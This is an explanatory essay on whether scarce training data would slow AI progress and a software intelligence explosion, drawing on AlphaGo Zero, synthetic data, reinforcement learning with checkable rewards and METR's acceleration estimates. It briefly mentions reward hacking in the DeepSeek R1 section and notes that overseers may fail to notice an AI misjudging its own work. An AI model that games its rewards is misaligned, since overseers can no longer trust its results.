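### Learning a new skill after pretraining

The totals may also be the wrong thing to compare. A pretrained model such as GPT-3 can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point about teenage drivers, who start lessons after nearly two decades of something like pretraining. A fair comparison would therefore start with a machine that already understands roads and objects.

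Patel has two answers. The first is that Waymo and Tesla have used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager takes in over 16 years of life. The second is that language models still need a lot of help with each new skill after pretraining. Developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, whereas a person who can already program doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language. During reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times.

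These purchases don't show the minimum amount of data needed, since a company with a large budget has little reason to look for it. But if a few examples in the input were enough for reliable work, developers probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on expert data. A model also loses what it learned from its input once that input is gone, unless someone stores the information or trains the model on it, whereas a new employee remembers what they learned last week.

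*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared small models' progress on several hundred common words with records of when children learn them. The researchers trained the models on 24 million words of conversations with children, including the children's own speech. Only the children learned faster as they went on. Lenat had expected Cyc to speed up in the same way.

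### Has sample efficiency improved?

Models are far more capable than they were in 2019, but this doesn't prove that they learn more from each token. Patel thinks it is unclear whether developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years, and attributes most of the models' improvement to more and better data.

The usual measures of algorithmic progress can't settle this question, because they count the computing power needed to reach a given score, not the number of tokens. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, uses this kind of measure, so its results can be converted into tokens only roughly. Under Chinchilla's rule, model size and the amount of text each grow with the square root of computing power. The 3.7-fold saving in computing power from six years of published training methods therefore cuts the number of tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9,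 and the 12-fold saving from better text cuts it by a factor of about 3.5.

On these figures, learners improved more slowly than the text did. But the experiment was very small, and Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from a few changes that help more as computing power grows. A small experiment would miss most of that benefit.

Contests with a fixed dataset measure sample efficiency more directly, because nobody can win by finding better text. Their results suggest that sample efficiency improved slowly partly because hardly anyone was trying to improve it. Weight decay and ensembles, both decades old, raised it two- to tenfold once researchers treated text as scarce and computing power as unlimited. These early gains may not continue at the same rate, since they came quickly from standard methods that had never been adjusted for scarce text.

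### From a billion tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Muennighoff and colleagues used up to 178 billion different tokens, about 1/200 of Qwen3's training text, so their finding that training for four epochs on the same text works almost as well as using new text is the best supported at large scale. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on at most 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/22,000 of Qwen3's total. They predict that the fivefold gain would stay the same with more text, but they base this on curves fitted to only four dataset sizes, and most of the points are themselves extrapolations.

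It is also uncertain how useful repetition would be for the largest models. The formula from Chai and Xiong implies that it would do them almost no harm, because the damage depends on the number of parameters per different token. Four epochs add about 0.01 bits per byte of text to the prediction error of a model trained with 20 tokens per parameter, repeats included. For a model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion different tokens, the formula gives an increase of about 0.0005. By contrast, the experiments in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), on models with up to 600 million parameters, suggest that computing power becomes a poorer substitute for new text as models and datasets grow. Chai and Xiong argue that this approach magnifies small errors because it infers the value of a repeat from a fitted formula, whereas they measured it directly. But the largest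 model in their experiments had only 2 billion parameters, and they measured prediction error, not what the models could do.

For ensembles, computing power is the bigger obstacle. The Slowrun ensemble had 180 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a developer with 30 trillion tokens would need more than 5 quadrillion parameters, about a thousand times Patel's guess for today's leading models. Both the parameters and the text would be 300,000 times larger than in the contest, so training for the same number of epochs would take about 90 billion times as much computing power. Distillation reduces the computing power needed to run the finished model, but the developer still has to train the ensemble first. Developers can expect to have enough computing power to get part of the tenfold gain on a small collection, such as medical records or texts in a less widely spoken language,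 long before they have enough to get it on the whole web.

Even a full tenfold gain would postpone a shortage of text by less than two years if the need for text grew at Epoch AI's rate of 3.7 times a year.

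## Can machines make their own training data?

Training for several epochs and averaging models can only stretch the text that people have already written. A machine that made good training data for itself would not be limited by that supply, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero made its own data for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by imitating human experts, but AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and began by playing random moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

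### How self-play produces a training signal

A program that merely imitated its own games would learn nothing from them. AlphaGo Zero improved because it combined its games with lookahead and with the rules for scoring:

1. A neural network examines a position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win, from −1 to 1.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue. They favour moves that the network rates highly or that the program has rarely tried. The moves that hold up best receive the most simulations, which gives a new set of probabilities, π, usually better than the network's own.
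3. The program plays both sides, choosing its moves by π, until the game ends. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training brings p closer to π and v closer to z by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty that discourages memorisation.
5. The improved network guides the next round of simulations, which find better moves still.

The search uses computing power to find slightly better moves than the network would choose without it, so the network always has better moves to imitate. After a longer run of 40 days, the final network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

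Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on records of human games. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it after less than a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of professionals' standard corner sequences, and later tended to play previously unknown variations instead. It was slow to learn "ladders", a type of capture that human beginners learn early.

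AlphaGo Zero's three-day run took 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many, so its sample efficiency was very poor. This hardly mattered, because each game took little computing power.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson concluded

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. Hanson had argued that accumulated human knowledge would prevent any single system from pulling far ahead, but DeepMind discarded centuries of Go knowledge and built a stronger player. Yudkowsky also stressed that within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program needing to improve its own design.

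Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system. He predicted that Hanson's side might say the real world contains many "empirical bits" that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks, and that people have collected these bits over centuries. This is his wording of the data-bottleneck objection, which he opposed. He asked people to write the assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if people relied on it and it was false.

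Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. His claim was about a single system overtaking the rest of the world across all the tasks in an economy. He expected such a system to need a complicated combination of tools, and thought human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress. In an earlier exchange about Go, he had written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large innovations are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

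One commenter suggested that if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complex, that would favour Yudkowsky, and Hanson called this a reasonable test. Language models have since passed much of it, because one basic design has served for everything from translation to programming. But they also needed trillions of tokens of human text, which AlphaGo Zero's success had given no reason to expect. Go couldn't settle the dispute about empirical bits, because everything there is to know about the game follows from its rules.

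### Szabo's "simulable arenas"

In his 2011 blog post comparing computers to Helen Keller, Szabo had already predicted where machines would learn quickly. He had worked with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs and keep those that score best in a simulation. Such a program can learn about the real world only to the extent that the simulation is accurate, and Szabo thought most simulations were woefully incomplete. He therefore expected incremental improvements rather than runaway growth. These improvements would be "much greater in simulable arenas and much smaller in others", and would spread slowly as simulations got better.

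Szabo's main example was John Koza, who had found about 20 useful inventions in about 20 years of evolving designs by computer. Most of them involved electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. A program that evolves better versions of its own code has to run each version to find out how well it learns. He was right that this takes a lot of computing power, but it doesn't require any new facts about the outside world.

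A program that implements the rules of Go simulates the game perfectly, so AlphaGo Zero fits the prediction well. Szabo didn't discuss tasks that nobody can simulate but where a program can still check a finished answer. These include mathematics and much of programming, the areas where language models gained most from making their own data.

### Rewriting and filtering text

Unlike a game, ordinary prose has no rules that determine a winner, but developers can still use a language model to produce more of it. The simplest way is to have the model rewrite existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. A new model trained on a mix of these versions and the originals learned about three times as fast as one trained on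 the originals alone.

A rewritten page contains only facts from the original or from the model that rewrote it. Rewriting helps because a model trained on several wordings of a fact can't rely on memorising one of them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting with plain repetition in its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025). A model trained ten times on the original texts answered 23.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritings answered 28.9%. Rewriting helps with a shortage of quantity and sometimes of quality, but hardly at all with a shortage of coverage.

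Filtering can produce text that is better than the model's usual output. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Of 100 solutions, the checker accepts 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. A new model trained on them would have much better examples than the old model typically produced. The improvement comes from the checker, since one that accepted solutions at random would leave the share of correct ones at 20%.

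### Model collapse

In July 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* in *Nature*, and many readers took it as proof that synthetic data could not work. The team trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. The models became steadily worse. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

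Part of the cause is that rare things disappear. If a fact appears in one text in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 texts, there is a 37% chance that none contains it. If none does, the next model can't learn the fact, and neither can any later one. Each model also adds its own mistakes, which later models learn as if they were true.

The experiment depended on discarding the original articles. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of them in every generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues examined the more realistic case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), where developers keep all the old data and add the new. For a simple statistical model that fits a line to data, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations n. If the data accumulate, the error of the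 first generation is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is therefore 100 times the original in one case and 1.63 times in the other. The team found the same pattern when they trained small language models on children's stories.

This removes the strongest argument that synthetic text must ruin a model. It doesn't show that unfiltered synthetic text is useful, since a 64% rise in error is still worse than not using the text. A model can surpass the writer of its training data only with the help of a separate judge.

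### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies that separate judge. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in January 2025 with its R1 models. DeepSeek started from V3, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and repeated a cycle much like this:

1. The training program picks a problem that has a known answer, or a programming task that comes with tests.
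2. The model writes several attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning before the final answer.
3. A checking program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small extra reward can encourage the right format.
4. The training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage,

   A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

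5. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one −0.58. The model therefore learns more from each rare success than from each failure, without anyone showing it a worked solution.

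DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero entirely in this way, without human examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It reached 86.7% when it attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 in four stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists: training on some readable examples, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, training on a broader set of examples to restore its general abilities, and a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks.

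In the second round, neural networks scored how helpful and safe the answers were. DeepSeek avoided scoring answers this way while the model was learning to reason, because a model trained intensively to score well may find answers that get high scores without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

R1-Zero generated its own solutions, but people had supplied the problems and the answers. Developers have since begun to automate the production of those too. *ReSyn* (2026) uses the same cycle with synthetic environments, in which each question comes with its own program for checking answers.

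### Does the training add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged the common assumption that language models were discovering new ways to reason, as AlphaGo Zero had found moves that no person had taught it. The paper tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts (1 − 0.99^256). A model with a 90% chance on each attempt is almost certain to solve it within 256, so the two models differ greatly on the first attempt but only slightly after 256.

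Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. Most of the models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

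Lucky guesses are a possible weakness of this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a machine that guessed at random 256 times per problem would get 23% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could judge the reasoning on six AIME problems that the untrained model rarely solved, and on five of these it had reasoned correctly at least once. The effect also appeared in programming tasks, where passing a full set of tests by chance is nearly impossible.

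Later experiments explain the finding in more detail. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles in which the numbers had invented names. Some puzzles are easier to solve forwards, by carrying out the operations in order, and others backwards, by undoing them. After reinforcement learning, versions of the model that had been taught only one method scored roughly 50% to 60% on longer puzzles. A version that had been taught both scored at least 95%. It picked between the methods at random at first, but learned to choose the one that suited each puzzle. It also got better at using each method, but no version developed a new one. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning greatly improved skills that models had practised, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a qualitatively new strategy.

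This limit arises because when every attempt at a problem fails, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. This affects the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

### The edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) investigated when reinforcement learning does extend the range of problems a model can solve. Because nobody knows exactly what data commercial models were pretrained on, they pretrained their own small models on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the models' first-attempt scores but did not help them solve more problems within 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found.

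The result changed when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally. They then solved more problems within 128 attempts, including some with 15 to 20 operations, which they had almost never solved before. Practising on the longest problems did not have this effect, because the models almost never succeeded and so received almost no reward.

The two sides are largely compatible. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model chooses each step correctly half the time, its chance of completing the solution is 0.5^50, less than one in a quadrillion. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy at each step to 95%, the chance becomes 7.7%. Every step was already within the model's ability, but nobody could have run enough attempts to see the whole solution. Whether this counts as a new ability or a better use of old ones is mostly a matter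 of wording, but the change is enormous for a forecast of what AI can do.

A little outside information can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each model 256 attempts at a large set of mathematics problems to find those at the limit of its ability. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 of these problems, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models weren't teaching themselves, since the solutions came from a teacher, but the result suggests that the amount of outside information needed can be very small.

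### How much can one reward teach?

Even when a model succeeds often enough to learn, a reward of 0 or 1 says very little. An attempt that succeeds with probability p supplies at most

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when success and failure are equally likely.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
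| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

Self-play avoids the lower rows of the table because two equal players each win about half their games. AlphaGo Zero's search also gave it a training target for every move, so it didn't have to learn from the game's result alone.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models receive from reinforcement learning and pretraining. In pretraining, a token can supply up to 16 bits at first and around 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives one bit, or a million tokens on longer tasks. Ord therefore estimated that an hour of computing spent on reinforcement learning offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less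 information than an hour spent on pretraining. He warned that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning works far better than this comparison suggests. Models often improve greatly within a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes within ten. The essay argues that every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting tokens has little to do with that task. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

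According to the essay, a few well-aimed bits of information can produce dramatic gains only in a model that is already close to the goal. Choosing among a million ways of reasoning that a model already knows takes only 20 bits, but learning a language takes vastly more. Before reinforcement learning, developers therefore train models on examples of the desired kind of work, a stage they call mid-training. Much of that data still comes from people or stronger models.

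The amount of computing power needed for further gains is less certain. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's published test scores to estimate that a developer would have to use 10,000 times more computing power on reinforcement learning to get the same benefit as using 100 times more on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data on reinforcement learning to be confident in such a figure.

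### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can surpass people without collecting new data from the world, because proofs don't depend on measurements. If AI needed such data, it should have stalled once it had learned the mathematics people had published.

Mathematics also has a nearly perfect way to check proofs. In the language Lean, a mathematician or a machine writes a statement and its proof in a form that a program can check, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A lucky guess at the final answer is not enough, and there is almost no room for reward hacking. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

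DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how such a judge can turn a limited supply of human problems into much more training data. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A language model translated about a million problems written by people into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving any of these, including some that were false or differed from the original problem. For the hardest problems, it generated millions of variations and practised on those first. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of more than 600 human contestants solved.

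AlphaProof improved by finding its own proofs, without new measurements of the world. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side of the 2017 exchange, but it doesn't test the assumption about empirical bits, because mathematics needs them as little as Go does. AlphaProof also had more human help than AlphaGo Zero. It started from a language model trained on human writing, and people wrote the problems its formal statements were based on.

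R1-Zero and AlphaProof both made their gains in fields where answers can be checked automatically. This also supports Szabo's prediction about where gains would be greatest, if such fields count as "simulable".

### Tasks without an automatic check

No program can immediately tell whether a company's strategy is sound or a history book is insightful. If practice on mathematics and programming also made models better at such work, a developer might not need data about it. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

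DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than V3 on broad tests of knowledge as well as on mathematics and code, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the improvement on the knowledge tests mainly to questions on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the subjects closest to what the model had practised. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most of the models that had become good at mathematics had gained little in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Its gains carried over well to other fields when it was trained with reinforcement learning, but it often lost general abilities when it was trained to imitate worked solutions. The training method therefore seems to matter as much as the subject.

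What a model saw in pretraining matters too. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set their artificial problems in two kinds of story. During pretraining, the models saw difficult problems in one kind and only very simple ones, if any, in the other. Reinforcement learning on both kinds then taught them to solve difficult problems in the less familiar kind if it had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or none. Reasoning skills can spread to a new field, but apparently only if the pretraining data covers some of that field's basics.

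Ord hypothesizes that the gains will become narrower as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had many unplanned abilities because their training text covered thousands of subjects. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, improves what developers choose to reward. When DeepMind trained programs on Atari games, practice on one game usually interfered with learning another. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because language models start with much broader knowledge than those programs had.

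Developers can also try to build judges for tasks that have no automatic check. *CAPE* (2025) describes research in which different models largely agreed on whether answers in medicine, chemistry, economics and education were correct when they had an expert's answer for comparison. The models could still share a mistake. The method also needs an expert's answer for every training problem, so the number of people who can write good answers would still limit the supply of training data. *CAPE* proposes writing general rules once and applying them to many problems, which would reduce the labour but works only where experts can state what makes an answer good.

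Some tasks can be judged only by their real-world results, which take time to arrive. An AI that learned only from whether a month-long project succeeded would get at most one bit a month from each project. Running thousands of projects at once would help, as would partial scores along the way. A person managing such a project also learns from hundreds of events before it ends, most of which a single reward at the end doesn't capture.

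## Would a shortage of data slow an intelligence explosion today?

AI research includes both work that a program can check within minutes and judgements that prove right or wrong only months later. Forethought concludes in its essay of 8 September 2026 that a data shortage would slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over this research and speeds it up, but wouldn't stop the explosion from accelerating. The essay's author would be surprised if the shortage made the explosion take more than twice as long.

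Forethought expects developers to keep scaling up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. The software intelligence explosion would then happen inside a data centre, and afterwards AI would learn thousands of other jobs across the economy. The factor of two applies only to the explosion, not to any delay before it starts or while AI is learning those jobs.

### Before AI matches human researchers

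Forethought concedes that data could significantly delay the start of an intelligence explosion. AI models have plenty of computer code to learn from, but little data that demonstrates research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If reinforcement learning continues to produce narrow skills, a developer might have to record its researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of their work.

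OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

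A program can test inference code by running it, so a lack of automatic checks doesn't explain those failures. Poor coverage in the training data might explain them, because companies keep much of this code secret, but the work may also be harder. OpenAI could turn its own code and its record of every failure into training data. Forethought argues that the same is true of AI research in general, because the company that wants to automate the work also does it.

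OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says the company has reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Forethought thinks there is little data for AI to learn these skills from.

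### The human-quality ceiling

So far, developers have improved the quality of their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work, so they have relied on skills that people already have. They filter out poor web pages and hire experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, and the startup Mechanize makes practice tasks out of real software systems.

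Forethought calls the quality of the best such data the human-quality ceiling. Once AI is better than the best people, nobody can demonstrate the next level of skill, so the AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. It could think about each problem for a long time and then train a successor to reach the same answer quickly, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. It could also set itself tasks that nobody has done, because it is often easier to set a hard task and check the result than to do the task.

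Both methods use scarce computing power, so Forethought expects a single slowdown when AI passes the ceiling. The essay adds that data are already close to the ceiling in many fields, and that if progress hasn't slowed there, the effect must be small. Mathematics supports this view, since AI has gone on to prove theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But mathematics is also the most favourable case, because proof checkers work as well above the human level as below it.

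### The paradigm tax

The other slowdown comes from AI's own inventions. Forethought dates the start of the explosion to when a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. The AIs would be faster, more numerous and better read than the researchers, but they would probably still need far more examples to learn something new.

Human writing makes up for this weakness as long as the AIs work with familiar methods. A model learns about the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist. The AI could write a paper about its invention, but a learner that needs thousands of varied examples won't learn a technique well from one paper. So an AI that matched people at using today's methods could be worse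 than them at using the methods it invents. Forethought calls the resources needed to close this gap the paradigm tax.

A company could teach its AIs a new technique by having AI generate a large and varied set of examples, or by developing training methods that need fewer examples. It might instead avoid promising techniques that its AIs couldn't easily learn, which would also slow progress. The missing data would be about software, so the AI could produce them by running programs, without waiting for a cell culture or a clinical trial.

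Forethought gives two accounts of how long the tax lasts. According to the summary, AI faces a similar tax with each new paradigm because nothing has been written about it yet. According to the main text, AI eventually learns so well from a few examples that the tax disappears. Progress would keep accelerating in both cases, but neither account includes the possibility that the tax grows.

### Does the handicap stay the same?

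Forethought's central claim is that a lack of human data makes each stage of the explosion harder by roughly the same proportion. The essay illustrates this with steps that each take 50% longer, though it doesn't present 50% as an estimate. To see how much depends on the claim, suppose that without any data shortage, each step would take three-quarters as long as the one before:

| Effect of scarce data | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Ten steps in total |
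|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 9 | 6.75 | 45 |
| Constant 50% handicap | 18 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 68 |
| Handicap compounds by 20% a step | 14.4 | 13 | 11.7 | 94 |
| Handicap compounds by 50% a step | 18 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 324 |

With a constant handicap, the steps keep getting shorter. If the handicap grows by 50% at each step, the steps get longer, and ten of them take 27 years instead of less than four. In this example, steps stay about the same length if the handicap grows by a third each time, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. At 20% per step, progress still accelerates, but ten steps take slightly more than twice as long. Forethought could therefore be right that the explosion would accelerate but wrong about the factor of two.

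AlphaGo Zero is some evidence for a constant handicap. It ran 1,600 simulations per move both as a beginner and as the strongest player in the world, so better training data never cost more computing power per move. (Its rating did rise much more slowly late in training than at the start.)

The handicap may also grow. More advanced skills often take longer to practise. If each step required projects twice as long as the last, the same amount of work would give the AI half as many final results at each step. New techniques may also build on earlier ones that no person has written about, and the AI would then need to produce teaching material for all of them. Above the human-quality ceiling, experts would become less and less able to notice when an AI had misjudged its own work.

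Nobody has observed several such steps, so the question is still open. Developers could help by publishing how much computing power they use to produce training data that is better than their current model's output, and whether this amount grows from one model to the next. If it grew in proportion to everything else, it would look plausible that the shortage of data is a constant handicap.

### How much past progress came from data?

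Forethought thinks a shortage of data is unlikely to slow an intelligence explosion much. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a bigger problem, because forecasts of an explosion usually extrapolate past gains in efficiency, many of which may have come from better data. If such gains become harder to find once data is as good as the best that humans produce, the forecasts are too aggressive.

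In their small-scale experiment, Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to roughly 44-fold. Data account for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

If the data gains stopped and the model gains continued at the old rate, the same overall improvement would take 2.9 times as long. If the data gains continued at half their old rate, it would take 1.5 times as long, which happens to match Forethought's 50% illustration. To keep the delay below a factor of two, the data gains would have to continue at more than about a quarter of their old rate. These figures come from tiny models and cover only pretraining, but they show that the estimate could fail even if data improvements only slowed.

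Whether the explosion accelerates depends on what Forethought calls r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. If every gain took 50% more effort, r would stay the same. But if two-thirds of the gains disappeared permanently, r would fall to 0.5, and doubling the effort would make software only 1.4 times as efficient. Each round of improvement would then bring less than the one before.

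Whether a data shortage would slow an intelligence explosion therefore depends largely on what kind of work improves the data. Cindy Wu, a reader, objected to Patel that improving data is the hardest part of building general AI, since someone has to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that public pretraining data improved mainly through better filters and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers made without special knowledge of other fields. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who discussed the question with Patel, similarly thinks that automated researchers could find such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results.

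This is a good answer for pretraining, where researchers can test a filter in an afternoon. It is weaker for the data developers now buy from bankers, doctors and lawyers, because those experts supply knowledge that a filter can't create. Patel's evidence also comes only from data that was worse than the best human text, so there was always better text to find.

Forethought identifies a related threat to r. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so they would bring smaller gains if the supply of chips stopped growing. The essay says this could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but classes it as a limit on computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) later judged the effect to be small, assuming that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. He asked them to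 publish the data that would show whether he was right.

### Measured acceleration

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If a data shortage were already holding back leading developers, their progress should have slowed instead.

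Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on how one analyses the test scores. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and only 1.4 times when the calculation includes other developers' models.

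According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the idea that data are already a tight limit at Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about fields that lack clear answers, because most of the tests have clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how closely METR looked at data.

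METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculated how much faster AI must have made the researchers. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities depend on the computing power used for training and on software efficiency. If the growth in computing power stays the same, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

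software progress ∝ (labour × experiment computing power)^0.5

Without extra computing power, doubling software progress takes 4 times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

The formula has no separate term for data. If outside data were a third, equally important input that AI couldn't increase, the exponent would be 1/3, and the researchers would need 8 to 27 times as much effective labour. The staff's estimate lies within that range too, so the measured acceleration is compatible with data being an important input.

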